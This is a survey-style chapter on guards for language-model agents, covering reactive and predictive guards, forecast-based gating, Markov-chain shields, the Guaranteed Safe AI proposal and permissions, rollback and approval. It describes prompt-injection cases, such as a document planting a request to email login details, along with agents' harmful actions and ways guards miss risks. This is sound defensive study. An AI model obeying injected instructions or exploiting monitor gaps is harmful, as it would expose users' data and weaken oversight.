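Many guards for language-model agents are *reactive*, meaning that they judge whether a proposed action seems safe in the current situation. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes several. GuardAgent turns written safety requirements into checks that a program can run on each action. ShieldAgent compares the agent's behaviour with rules derived from safety policies, and AgentDoG is a language model trained to recognise unsafe behaviour by agents. Such guards can stop an agent from deleting files or leaking a password, because the danger is visible in the action itself.

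They have more trouble when the danger builds up over several steps. Suppose an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public link. Each action looks routine, but together they publish a confidential document.

Reactive and predictive guards differ less than their names suggest, since a language model that rejects a command to delete every file must know something about what the command does. But a reactive guard gives only a verdict, much as a safety critic gives only a score, while a predictive guard also states what it expects to happen, so someone can compare the forecast with the result.

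### How SafePred checks an action

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a mistake observed in practice. An agent setting up a programming project changed the version of Python used by the whole computer. The project then ran, so the change looked harmless. But the package manager and other important services depended on the old version, and repairing the damage could mean reinstalling the operating system.

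Their guard assumes that the agent is not malicious. Harm can come from the agent's own poor reasoning or from *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions for the agent in a web page or document. SafePred has four stages:

1. **Rules.** Before the task, a language model extracts safety rules from written policies and merges duplicates. SafePred adds a general rule that every action must serve the user's task.
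2. **Forecast.** A language model acts as the world model. It receives a description of the screen, the proposed action, the task, the rules, the agent's plan and up to seven earlier steps. It predicts the immediate change on the screen and the long-term effect on the task, such as an obstacle that the agent could not remove later.
3. **Blocking.** The model lists the rules that the action would break, and SafePred turns the list into a risk score r. The agent may choose only from the actions whose score does not exceed a threshold τ:

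$$A_t^{\text{safe}} = \{a \in A_t \mid r_t(a) \le \tau\}$$

4. **Replanning.** If no proposed action passes, the world model explains which rule is at stake, what would happen and what the agent could do instead. The agent revises its plan and proposes a new action, which SafePred checks again.

The formula resembles the rule for the drone's shield, which permits moves whose crash risk is at most ε, except that r stands for the severity of the predicted violations rather than their probability. The threshold of 0.7 therefore does not mean a 70% chance of harm. In the four cases that Chen and colleagues describe in detail, every blocked action scored 0.8 and every permitted one scored 0.

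SafePred uses the model to make a single judgment about the action's long-term effect. It does not simulate later steps one at a time, because errors would build up from one predicted screen to the next. This forecast is therefore more like a safety critic with a written explanation than like the lookahead of the Atari shields.

In one case, an agent had written a script that needed administrator rights and was about to run it. The world model predicted that the computer would ask for a password and that the agent would type the word "password". SafePred blocked the action because the agent would be guessing a credential, which might also end up in a log. The agent then stopped at the prompt and waited for the user. In another case, a document that the agent was formatting contained a fake request to email login details to an outside address. When the agent proposed an email to that address,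 SafePred blocked it, and the agent went back to formatting.

Unlike the tank's shield, SafePred has no proof that a safe action is always available. Its algorithm stops after a fixed number of failed proposals and doesn't specify what the agent should do next.

### What SafePred added to a reactive guard

Chen and colleagues tested an agent based on GPT-4o on two benchmarks. OS-Harm contains desktop tasks with planted instructions or opportunities for careless mistakes, and WASP contains prompt-injection attacks on web agents. They mainly compared their guard with HarmonyGuard, a reactive guard that checks the agent's output against written rules and suggests corrections. Both guards used the same language model.

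| Guard | OS-Harm: followed the rules | OS-Harm: completed | WASP: followed the rules | WASP: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 22% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| General safety prompt | 95% | 16% | 77.4% | 54.8% |
| Rules in the prompt | 92% | 17% | 89.3% | 61.9% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93% | 24% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99% | 35% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

SafePred did best on every measure, but the test conditions favored it because Chen and colleagues took each benchmark's rules from the paper that introduced the benchmark. An agent in an office would have to work with rules written by people who don't know which mistakes it will make.

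The case for forecasting depends mainly on the OS-Harm tasks with delayed risks, such as insecure code or changes that make later problems harder to detect. There were 44 of these, and the published percentages correspond to the following numbers of tasks:

| Guard | Followed the rules | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 10 |
| General safety prompt | 44 | 1 |
| HarmonyGuard | 41 | 3 |
| SafePred without long-term forecasts | 41 | 10 |
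| SafePred | 44 | 11 |

(For SafePred's completed tasks, the paper prints 35%, which is its figure for all 100 OS-Harm tasks. Its other results imply 11 of 44, or 25%.)

SafePred had no violations, while HarmonyGuard, SafePred without long-term forecasts, and the agent without a guard each had three. This is consistent with forecasts preventing delayed harm, but there were almost no violations to prevent, and a difference of three tasks could easily be luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks concentrate on immediate violations and hardly represent delayed harm.

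Most of the extra completed tasks on OS-Harm came from the other 56 tasks, where completions rose from 12 without a guard to 24 with SafePred. Some of this improvement probably has little to do with safety. In one case, an agent kept clicking the same "Edit bookmark" button without making progress. SafePred treated the repetition as a violation of the rule that actions must serve the task, and suggested opening the bookmark manager instead. That is good advice, but a guard could give it without predicting any harm.

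Forecasts made little difference when the guards only had to label single steps as safe or unsafe. On recorded WASP runs, SafePred labeled 90.6% of steps correctly, HarmonyGuard 89.5%, and a third guard, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, 89.4%. The third guard wrongly flagged 2.5% of safe steps, compared with 4.5% for SafePred.

On OS-Harm, SafePred used nearly twice as many tokens as an unguarded agent and took about three times as long. HarmonyGuard was equally slow. A small version, SafePred-8B, followed the rules on 94% of tasks and completed 23%. It was trained on about 1,500 forecasts that larger models had made on OS-Harm itself, so this result is weak evidence of how it would perform on other benchmarks.

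SafePred failed mainly by treating an attacker's text as an ordinary warning instead of a threat. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to vague rules. A world model can correctly predict that an email will be sent and still misjudge the risk if the rules don't make clear which emails are harmful.

### Four later predictive guards

Zhao and colleagues describe three other guards from 2026 that combine a forecast with a safety judgment. SafeMCP looks ahead, filters the agent's tools, and stops individual actions. JANUS trains the forecaster and the judge together, and rewards forecasts that help the judge reach the right verdict. This addresses a weakness of guards like SafePred, whose world model may describe the next screen accurately but omit the one detail that matters. SeerGuard protects agents that operate phones. It screens the user's instruction, then predicts the next screen for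 each action and assesses the risk.

DreamGuard, the fourth, predicts a numerical summary of the run instead of writing a forecast. A language model turns each observation and action into a list of numbers. A small recurrent network carries a running summary from step to step and predicts what that summary would be after the proposed action. This design is close to Dreamer, the learned model behind several of the Atari shields. Two outputs then estimate whether the action is dangerous in itself and whether the run so far is heading towards danger.

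To train the second output, Lin and colleagues give the steps before a dangerous action a label that fades with distance:

$$y_t = e^{-(t_{\text{haz}} - t - 1)/\rho}$$

Here t_haz is the step with the dangerous action, and ρ sets how quickly the label fades. The dangerous action gets a label of 1, and steps too far before it get 0. In the shared file example, suppose the agent finds the file, moves it, and creates the public link in consecutive steps, and ρ is 2. Creating the link and moving the file both get a label of 1, and finding the file gets about 0.61. The network can therefore learn to raise a warning before the link exists.

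DreamGuard averages these warnings over recent steps, combines the average with the estimate for the current action, and then allows the action, blocks it or pauses the agent. Lin and colleagues used safe runs to set the thresholds, so that only a chosen share of such runs should trigger an alarm. As with the robot arm's filter for unfamiliar situations, this limits false alarms but not missed dangers.

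Each DreamGuard check takes about 25 milliseconds. On SafetyDrift, the benchmark that supplied its training data, DreamGuard flagged 96.3% of unsafe runs and 3.7% of safe ones. On three benchmarks it had not trained on, it flagged 74% to 77% of unsafe runs and 10% to 29% of safe ones. Predicting the next state reduced false alarms on one of these three. A version that judged only the current state caught about as many unsafe runs there, but it flagged 25.4% of safe runs, compared with 9.8% for the full system.

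Lin and colleagues also ran SafePred on the four benchmarks. It flagged 15% to 38% of the unsafe runs and took 7 to 19 seconds per check. Researchers have little reason to tune a competitor's method, so these detection rates may be too low. Still, they are so far below SafePred's results on OS-Harm and WASP that its success there probably depended on having rules that fitted those tests.

DreamGuard gains speed by not explaining what it expects to happen or suggesting a safer action, so the agent has to work out for itself why it was stopped.

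### Testing the forecast separately from the guard

SafePred forecasts, blocks, advises and rewrites plans, so a better safety score could come from any of these. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao and colleagues compared three arrangements:

- **No prediction.** The agent acts on its own reasoning.
- **Optional prediction.** The agent can ask a world model about an action, but it decides whether to ask and what to do with the answer.
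- **Gate.** The world model checks the agent's actions before they run. If the gate blocks one, the agent has to revise it, and the gate checks the new version.

Suppose an agent is about to publish a report that still contains people's names. Without predictions, the agent may not notice them. If predictions are optional, it may request one, receive a warning and publish anyway. The gate can block publication until the names are removed.

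Four language models served as agents. In the main tests, each also acted as its own world model, making forecasts in SafePred's style. The digital tasks came from HarnessAudit, a benchmark of workflows with rules about which tools, records and information an agent may use. Its adherence score runs from 0 to 100 and falls with each violation of these rules, while its completion score gives credit for partly finished work.

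| Agent | Adherence: none / optional / gate | Completion: none / optional / gate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 |

The gate raised adherence for all four agents. Gemini's adherence rose only a little, with no loss in task completion. Qwen's rose by more than eight points, and it completed almost as many tasks as before. GLM's rose by ten points, but its completion rate fell by more than eight. Optional predictions made two agents slightly safer and two slightly less safe.

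The household tasks came from IS-Bench, in which an agent controls a simulated robot to do jobs such as cleaning a fan or pouring water. The main measure for these tasks is the share of runs in which the agent finished the task and the benchmark could confirm that it did so safely.

| Agent | Confirmed safe and finished: none / gate | Finished: none / gate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 23.0% / 22.4% | 77.6% / 77.6% |
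| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 20.4% / 33.0% | 96.2% / 92.6% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 28.3% / 21.2% | 98.7% / 94.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 27.5% / 26.0% | 97.5% / 94.0% |

Only Gemini benefited on this measure, and GLM did clearly worse. Some of the remaining runs may have been safe, because the benchmark could not evaluate every safety check. Among the runs it could evaluate, GPT-5.6-Terra improved slightly with the gate, from 29.4% to 31.6%, and GLM still got worse.

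The gate increased the average number of tokens per digital task from about 135,000 to 850,000, a factor of 6.3, and household tasks used 3.2 times as many tokens. Each check has to include the history and the rules again, and each blocked action leads to another proposal and another check.

The trade-off remained when Gemini-3.7-Flash or DeepSeek-V4-Flash replaced Qwen as the Qwen agent's world model. The gate raised adherence by about three or four points, less than with Qwen's own forecasts, and still lowered completion slightly.

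### Agents that ignore or misread forecasts

Optional predictions had weak results partly because agents often didn't request them. Agents called the world model in 25% to 47% of runs on digital tasks and in at most 16% on household tasks, where GPT-5.6-Terra never called it.

When agents did request a forecast, it rarely made their actions safer. On digital tasks, the action after a forecast differed from the original proposal about nine times in ten, but the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe was between 0% and 20%. Qian and colleagues had reported similar problems in January 2026, in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*. According to Zhao and colleagues, that paper found that agents may seldom use a world model offered as a tool, or may misinterpret its predictions, and that forcing them to simulate did not consistently help.

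An agent can mistake a forecast for permission to act. In one of Zhao and colleagues' recorded runs, an agent had prepared a compliance report and asked for a forecast because filing the report would be irreversible. The world model found no private data in the report and put the risk at zero. The agent then filed it without further checks, and the benchmark recorded a violation of a rule about access to other cases. The forecast covered only the report's contents, but the agent treated it as clearance for the whole task.

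Another run shows how a correct warning can be lost even with a gate. An agent had to pour water into a mug that stood next to a live power strip:

1. The gate blocked the action, and the world model advised switching off the strip first.
2. The agent tried, but the simulator did not allow anyone to switch off that strip.
3. The agent proposed pouring the water again.
4. The world model noted that the strip was still live, but reasoned that careful pouring would make the hazard manageable. It put the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7.
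5. The gate let the agent pour, and the run failed its safety check.

The danger had not changed between the first proposal and the second. The tank's shield could not have given different results for the same danger, because it looks up each state in a fixed table. A language model generates a new assessment for each proposal, and a failed attempt to remove the hazard can change the result.

Some agents in the same study foresaw a danger without help. One switched off an electric fan before cleaning it because it had worked out that water and moving blades were hazards. A separate world model adds less for an agent that already makes such predictions in its own reasoning.

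### Missing risks that lie several actions ahead

In a separate test, where no agent acted on the forecasts, Zhao and colleagues found that forecasts become less reliable several actions ahead. They gave a model the history up to some point and the next proposed action, and asked it to predict whether that action or a particular later one would break a rule. The predictions extended to the sixth action on digital tasks and the third on household tasks, counting the proposed action as the first.

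The most important measure for a guard is *recall*, the share of risky actions that it detects:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{risky actions detected}}{\text{all risky actions}}$$

A model can have high accuracy but poor recall. If 5 actions in 100 are risky, a model that never gives a warning is right 95% of the time but detects none of them. Zhao and colleagues found a milder form of this in several models, whose recall dropped sharply beyond the first action while their accuracy stayed fairly steady. These models also became worse at naming the relevant rule, and a guard's advice is of little use if it concerns the wrong problem.

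The decline varied across models. Some recovered at later steps, and Qwen-AgentWorld, which was built to simulate environments for training, had comparatively stable recall when it judged later actions directly. Models often detected more risks with the full rules for the task than with rules extracted from other tasks.

Even a model that perfectly predicted how every program behaves would have some difficulty predicting whether an agent's fourth action will be harmful, because it would also have to predict the agent's second and third actions. The shields for the tank and the Atari games avoid this problem by checking whether a safe way to continue exists. The guards in this section don't check this, so they can warn that an agent is likely to do harm later but can't establish that it will still be able to avoid harm.

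*False Prophets* adds the general warning that errors in such a world model can let harmful actions through.

### Turning the forecasts upside down

A guard that relies on accurate forecasts should fail when they are wrong, so Zhao and colleagues tampered with the forecasts behind the gate on digital tasks. In the most extreme version, they reversed every forecast, so the gate blocked actions the world model had predicted to be safe and allowed those it had predicted to be risky. In a separate condition, they replaced the forecasts with the results of running each action in a sandboxed copy of the agent's environment. Each cell in the table gives adherence, then completion.

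| Information behind the gate | Qwen3.5-27B | GLM-5.3-Flash | Gemini-3.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 76.8 / 83.6 | 64.4 / 85.7 | 69.5 / 88.1 |
| Normal forecasts | 85.1 / 82.4 | 74.5 / 77.3 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| Reversed forecasts | 90.1 / 13.7 | 87.4 / 19.8 | 100.0 / 4.7 |
| Sandbox results | 84.7 / 78.3 | 73.8 / 78.6 | 82.4 / 89.7 |

All three agents scored higher for safety with reversed forecasts than with normal ones, but they finished almost nothing. They probably scored higher because an agent that can hardly act has few opportunities to break a rule. If 95 of 100 proposed actions are safe and the world model classifies all 95 correctly, a gate that uses the reversed forecasts blocks all 95.

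A higher adherence score therefore doesn't by itself show that a guard can tell safe actions from dangerous ones. Still, the normal gate may have done more than obstruct the agent. With it, Qwen gained 8.3 points in adherence and lost only 1.2 in completion, which would be hard to achieve by blocking actions indiscriminately. Obstruction could account for much more of GLM's improvement, because GLM gained 10.1 points in adherence but lost 8.4 in completion. A gate that blocked the same share of actions at random would be a useful further control, since it would show how much safety comes from blocking alone.

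Zhao and colleagues also replaced the explanation behind each verdict with unrelated text, such as a remark that the workspace contained several folders. Qwen's adherence rose to 88.6, and its completion fell to 71.9. The researchers take this as a sign that agents don't make proper use of a forecast's content. But the world model's original verdict of risky or not risky was unchanged, so the gate still had real information about which actions to stop. The agent lost the reason for the verdict, which would have helped it find another way to finish the task. With Gemini, the unrelated text lowered both scores.

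### Running the action in a copy first

The sandbox is the closest equivalent to the emulator in the Atari games. Before an action takes effect, the gate runs it in a copy of the current state, and a program checks the result against the safety rules. Because the gate runs the action instead of forecasting its result, this step has no forecast error. If a draft report contains private names, publishing it in the copy exposes them only there.

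The benefits depended on the agent. Gemini's adherence was ten points higher than with normal forecasts, and it completed slightly more tasks, so inaccurate forecasts had probably been reducing both. Qwen and GLM did no better than with forecasts from a language model. None of the three came close to perfect adherence, although the gate now had evidence of what each tested action did.

Part of the reason may be that the sandbox looks only one action ahead. If an agent deletes old log files, a check immediately afterwards will find nothing broken, but an auditor who needs those logs a month later cannot trace what happened. The same limitation made a five-step shield useless in *Bowling*. The program that inspects the copy can also recognise only the violations that someone has specified. And after an action passes the check, the agent may forget within a few steps the condition that made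 it safe.

A sandbox also requires a copy of everything the action affects. A folder is easy to copy, but a bank's payment system or the inbox of somebody at another company usually can't be copied. For actions that affect systems like these, a forecast may be the only thing an agent can check before it acts.

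## Formal models of software agents and the limits of scale

Unlike a language model's forecast, the water tank's shield came with a proof, because a program could check all 602 states of the tank's model. To do the same for an agent that runs a household or a computer, researchers first have to reduce the agent's situation to a few yes-or-no facts.

### From an agent's logs to a probability

In *ProbGuard*, Wang and Wei (2025) describe a guard of this kind, which they first named Pro2Guard. In their example, a household robot starts cooking and then gets a second task outside the kitchen. It must not stay away for more than 10 minutes while the stove is on.

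A program reduces each step of the robot's recorded runs to three facts: whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed. Each combination of these facts is a state, and the program counts how often each state follows each of the others. The frequencies form a *Markov chain*, a table that gives the probability of moving from each state to every other.

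While the robot works, the guard looks up the current state and calculates the probability that the robot will never enter an unsafe one. If this probability is below a threshold θ, the guard either stops the robot or adds a warning to the language model's prompt.

A chain with three states is enough to show the calculation: "stove on, robot away", "stove off" and "unsafe". The run ends in either of the last two. Suppose the logs contain 100 steps that begin with the stove on and the robot away. In 60 of them the robot stays away, in 34 it comes back and switches off the stove, and in 6 the time runs out. The probability p of eventually reaching the unsafe state then satisfies

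$$p = 0.60\,p + 0.34 \times 0 + 0.06 \times 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{0.06}{0.40} = 0.15$$

The chance of danger at the next step is 6%, but the chance that the run ends badly is 15%. The probability of staying safe is therefore 85%, which is below the threshold θ = 0.9 but above θ = 0.8, so only a guard with the higher threshold acts.

An event missing from the logs may still be possible. The program therefore adds a small number α to the count of every transition that the designers consider possible:

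$$\hat{P}(s_j \mid s_i) = \frac{n_{ij} + \alpha}{n_i + k_i\,\alpha}$$

Here n_ij is the number of recorded moves from state s_i to s_j, n_i is the number of all moves from s_i, and k_i is the number of possible next states. With α = 1, the value Wang and Wei use, the counts above become 61, 35 and 7, and p rises to 7/42, or about 17%. Suppose instead that the logs contain only ten steps: six in which the robot stays away, four in which it comes back, and none that ends badly. The counts become 7, 5 and 1, and p is 1/6, so the guard uses the same probability for a danger that has never occurred as for one that has occurred six times.

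### What the three facts leave out

The risk in the chain is 15% whether the robot left one minute ago or nine, because the state records only whether the time limit has passed. A Markov chain assumes that the future depends only on the present state, and this state is too coarse for that to be true. Wang and Wei name this as one of the main threats to their results, and their statistical guarantees don't cover it.

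Extra states can fix the problem. For traffic rules with a deadline, the guard adds a countdown. One rule gives a car 10 seconds to set off after the light turns green, or 100 of the driving software's control cycles. The countdown needs 103 states: one for each possible number of remaining cycles, from 100 to 0, one for when no deadline is running, and one for a violation. It can therefore multiply the size of the chain by 103.

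The chain also contains no actions. Its probabilities combine the agent's behaviour with that of its surroundings, so it can predict that this robot often reaches an unsafe state from its current one, but not what would happen if the robot acted differently. In this respect it resembles a safety critic more than the table a shield uses, although people can read its states.

The advantage of this is that the chain is built from counts of what the agent usually does, whereas a guard such as SafePred relies on a prediction of what the agent will do several actions later. But a new language model or prompt changes the agent's behavior, which makes the counts out of date even if the kitchen is the same. The guard's own warnings can also change the agent's behavior.

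### Stopping the robot and warning it

Wang and Wei tested the guard on simulated household tasks, with an agent that used GPT-4o-mini and 30 recorded runs for each task.

| Guard | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stops the agent, θ = 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stops the agent, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stops the agent, θ = 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stops the agent, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
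| Warns the agent, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest guard prevented 94% of the unsafe runs, but it also stopped 82% of the tasks that would otherwise have been completed. Halting 82% of runs at random would have prevented about 82% of the unsafe ones, so the chain added only a little at this setting. Stopping is also safe only if doing nothing is safe, which isn't the case when, for example, a robot halts before turning off a stove.

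Warnings worked much better, preventing 65% of the unsafe runs, but also reduced completed tasks by 20%. Some of this benefit may come simply from reminding the agent about safety. Zhao and colleagues found that agents broke fewer rules even when their guard used reversed forecasts, so a fair test of the chain would include the same warnings given at random moments.

The guard doesn't require a language model, and Wang and Wei also tested it on Apollo, a self-driving system, in seven simulated scenarios that end in a collision or a traffic violation. It gave a warning before every violation. With θ = 0.3, the guard warns only when its estimate of the risk exceeds 70%, whereas the delivery drone's shields acted at 3% or 5%. At that setting it raised no false alarms on safe drives, but in three of the seven scenarios the warning came less than a second before the violation. With θ = 0.7, the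 earliest warning came almost 39 seconds ahead, but the false-alarm rate on safe drives was 100%.

Thirty runs are also too few for a guarantee. Wang and Wei calculate that they would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs for the household tasks to be 95% confident that the estimated probability is within 10 percentage points of the true one. For driving they give 185 to 1,016, but only with a weaker method that treats every transition missing from the logs as impossible, including a crash that has never happened.

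### Thirty facts and forty

The largest household model for which Wang and Wei report a running time has 32 states, enough to represent five independent yes-or-no facts. Each additional fact of this kind doubles the number of states. The table shows the memory needed to store one 8-byte probability per state, and the time an agent would need to visit every state 100 times at one step per second.

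| Facts | States | Memory | Time for 100 visits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 256 bytes | 53 minutes |
| 10 | 1,024 | 8 kilobytes | 28 hours |
| 20 | about 1 million | 8 megabytes | 3.3 years |
| 30 | about 1.1 billion | 8.6 gigabytes | 3,400 years |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 8.8 terabytes | 3.5 million years |

Könighofer and colleagues report that the best shielding methods can handle environments with billions of states. Thirty yes-or-no facts give about a billion states, which is near that limit, and forty facts are well beyond it. Forty facts are very few for a software agent. A folder of forty files, each either present or deleted, already has 1.1 trillion possible states. If the probabilities have to be estimated from logs, a shortage of data will limit the size of the model long before memory does.

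Designers can delay the problem by leaving out details that don't affect safety, such as the temperature or the destination in the drone's case. They can also split the model into smaller ones. If the rule is that the agent must not delete any file marked as final, a verifier can check each file separately, and forty models with two states each have only 80 states together. This stops working when the files depend on one another, as they do in a large program.

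Scale is a bigger problem for models with continuous quantities. The grid that gives exact reachability values for a simple car has two dimensions for position and one for heading, so with 100 points per dimension it has 10⁶ cells. A drone with three coordinates for position and three for velocity needs 10¹² cells. The simulated humanoid that Ambadkar and colleagues protected has 348 state variables, so its grid would have 10⁶⁹⁶ cells. Learned value functions don't need a grid, but they lack the proof of safety that a grid provides.

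### Hidden facts and several agents

The calculations so far assume that the shield has access to the current state, but a software agent often doesn't know whether a backup exists or who else can open a folder. A shield can handle this by keeping a list of every state the agent might be in and permitting only actions that are safe in all of them. But five yes-or-no facts give 32 states, which can form about 4.3 billion such lists, so even a model this small can reach the limit.

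Könighofer and colleagues note that finding a policy under partial observation is hard and sometimes undecidable, meaning that no program can solve every case. Researchers have still built shields for non-trivial examples, though these shields permit only some of the safe actions.

Adding agents also multiplies the states, so ten agents with three facts each have as many joint states as one agent with thirty. Suppose two agents tidy a disk that holds two copies of a backup. Either agent can safely delete one copy, but if each deletes a different one, the backup is gone. A central shield that monitors both agents can permit the first deletion and block the second. Separate shields that can't communicate need a rule fixed in advance for which agent may delete anything. According to Könighofer and colleagues, both central and decentralised shields exist, although most verification problems for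 distributed systems are undecidable.

### Obstacles that more computing would not remove

Even if a computer could handle any number of states, somebody would still have to write down which ones are harmful. This is easy for a rule that a stove can't stay on past a time limit. It's much harder for a public link to a document, which may be a leak or what the user asked for, depending on the contents and on what the user has agreed with other people. Wang and Wei leave the definition of an unsafe state to experts in each field, and their code for extracting the facts took 200 to 250 lines for each of their two applications.

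People and other software are also difficult to model. Logs of past behaviour are little help in predicting an attacker who changes tactics because of the guard. The tank's designers avoided probabilities by accounting for everything the water could do, but a person who receives an email could do almost anything with it, including publishing it. A shield that guarded against every possibility would block every email. In *Safe Autonomous Agents via Shielding*, Könighofer (2026) calls an accurate world model the central assumption of shielding.

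### The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose extending this kind of proof to powerful AI systems. Their 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Nora Ammann, another of them, summarises the design in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). It has three parts:

- a **world model**, which describes what the AI system's outputs could bring about
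- a **safety specification**, which says which outcomes are acceptable
- a **verifier**, which checks that an output meets the specification according to the world model.

The tank's shield has the same parts: the abstraction, the temporal-logic formula, and the program that solves the game. But in the version that Steve Omohundro, also a co-author, describes in a comment on Ammann's post, the AI system itself has to supply a proof along with its solution. A *gatekeeper* checks the proof and lets the solution take effect only if the proof is valid. Finding a proof can be extremely difficult, but checking one takes little computation, so people could use a system they don't trust.

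Ammann argues that the world model doesn't have to be exact. A proof can rely on a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, even if the actual temperature is unknown, as long as the prediction is true. She also suggests comparing the model with incoming observations and handing control to a trusted backup system if they disagree, a protection the tank's shield lacks.

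### What became of ARIA's programme

The main attempt to put the proposal into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple designed for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in mid-2024 and aimed to show that AI could run critical systems behind a gatekeeper. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, April 2025) describes two of nine projects on applications. One set out to use PRISM, the software that calculates ProbGuard's probabilities, to check AI systems that manage business processes. The other concerned a power grid with millions of car batteries and heat pumps.

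In late 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of this plan that set aside £18 million for a team to develop the machine learning that a gatekeeper would need. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA also dropped the second round of projects on physical systems, though the existing ones continue to their planned end. A gatekeeper cannot protect people from a model that anyone can run without it, and ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, says that progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

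Ammann now directs the programme, with Dalrymple as an adviser. In the revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme, which ends in 2027, now concentrates on tools that let AI agents write software together with proofs that it is correct, beginning with cybersecurity. ARIA is funding teams to build security-critical components in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks the results.

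Software is a sensible field for proofs, because a program's code already specifies what the program will do. Earlier projects showed that the approach can work. Ammann cites seL4, a verified operating-system kernel that withstood sustained attacks by testers, including when it ran on a helicopter. More recently, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, AI agents helped prove properties of parts of the Signal messaging protocol in a four-week project. They correctly failed to complete the proof for older versions with known flaws.

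But the new aim leaves the original question largely untested, because a verified email program can work as specified and still send a confidential file to the wrong person.

### Objections to the proposal

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that physics, chemistry and biology lack anything close to a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions well enough for strong proofs. In reply, Agustín Martínez Suñé points out that the proposal doesn't require a zero failure rate, because a specification can set a limit on the probability of harm. Ammann answers that a model can be true without being complete.

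Both replies are right, but they don't show that a true model would be useful. A model that allows any outcome would be true, yet no action would be safe under it. One critic commenting on Ammann's post calls it "risible" to claim that true and informative models are feasible here, and another asks what such a model of human psychology would look like. The proposal is much more convincing for railways and aircraft, where engineers already work with such models, than for an AI system that talks to people.

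Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who develops software-testing tools, makes two further objections in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. The first is that even a small language model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. This doesn't apply to a gatekeeper, which checks the network's output rather than the network itself. The second is that a world model only replaces one problem with another, since somebody then has to show that the model matches reality. The new problem is sometimes easier, though. Engineers can measure the largest flow through a pipe, but they can't tell from inspecting a neural network what it will do when the tank is nearly full. They have no comparable measurement when the agent is dealing with a person instead of a tank.

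Critics also ask why a system with a guarantee would need monitoring. One good reason is that the guarantee can lapse without warning, as the tank's does if the inflow exceeds what the model allows.

Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark proposed that DNA synthesis machines should make only provably safe sequences. Hatfield-Dodds objected that proving a sequence harmless to humans would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied that the machine would only have to prove that a sequence is on a list approved by a safety board. This is feasible because the machine no longer has to predict what the DNA does, but the board has to do so beforehand.

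### Permissions, rollback and approval

An approved list is a *permission rule*, which states what an agent may do without forecasting each action. A software agent might be allowed to read one folder and write to another, but not to send anything outside the company. The rule holds however badly the agent reasons, and a program can check it immediately.

Whoever writes the rule assumes that every permitted action is acceptable in every situation and in any combination. But opening the tank's valve isn't acceptable in every situation, and permissions to move files and share folders, though each reasonable, together let the agent leak files. A rule strict enough to prevent the leak would also stop the agent from sharing anything the user wants to share.

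*Snapshots with rollback* save a copy of the system's state before the agent acts and restore it if something goes wrong. They don't require a list of dangerous actions. They would have been a good remedy for the agent that changed the Python version of a whole computer, because nobody would have had to foresee which services would break.

Rollback works only if the harm stays inside the system that was saved and somebody notices it in time. Restoring a mailbox doesn't retrieve an email from the people who have read it. If an auditor discovers after a month that the agent deleted some logs, the snapshot may no longer exist, and even if it does, restoring the whole system would wipe out a month of other work. Copying back only the logs avoids this, but somebody has to work out what else depended on them.

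*Human approval* covers actions that rollback can't undo. The agent proposes to send an email or pay an invoice, and a person decides whether to allow it. The person, rather than the software, has to predict what the action will do, often with less information than the agent has. For example, a request to share a folder looks harmless to someone who doesn't know what the agent put in it an hour earlier. Approval also takes time. Reviewing 200 requests a day at 30 seconds each takes 100 minutes, and a person who hurries through them will check less.

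The three safeguards work best together, with permissions to exclude what the agent never needs, snapshots for changes the system can reverse, and approval for the rest. Someone still has to decide which actions belong in which group. The labels that Kovalenko and Redchych attach to tools can help, but deciding whether an effect can be undone still requires a prediction about the world outside the agent. For example, saving a file to a folder is no longer reversible once somebody sets the folder to synchronise with a customer's computer.
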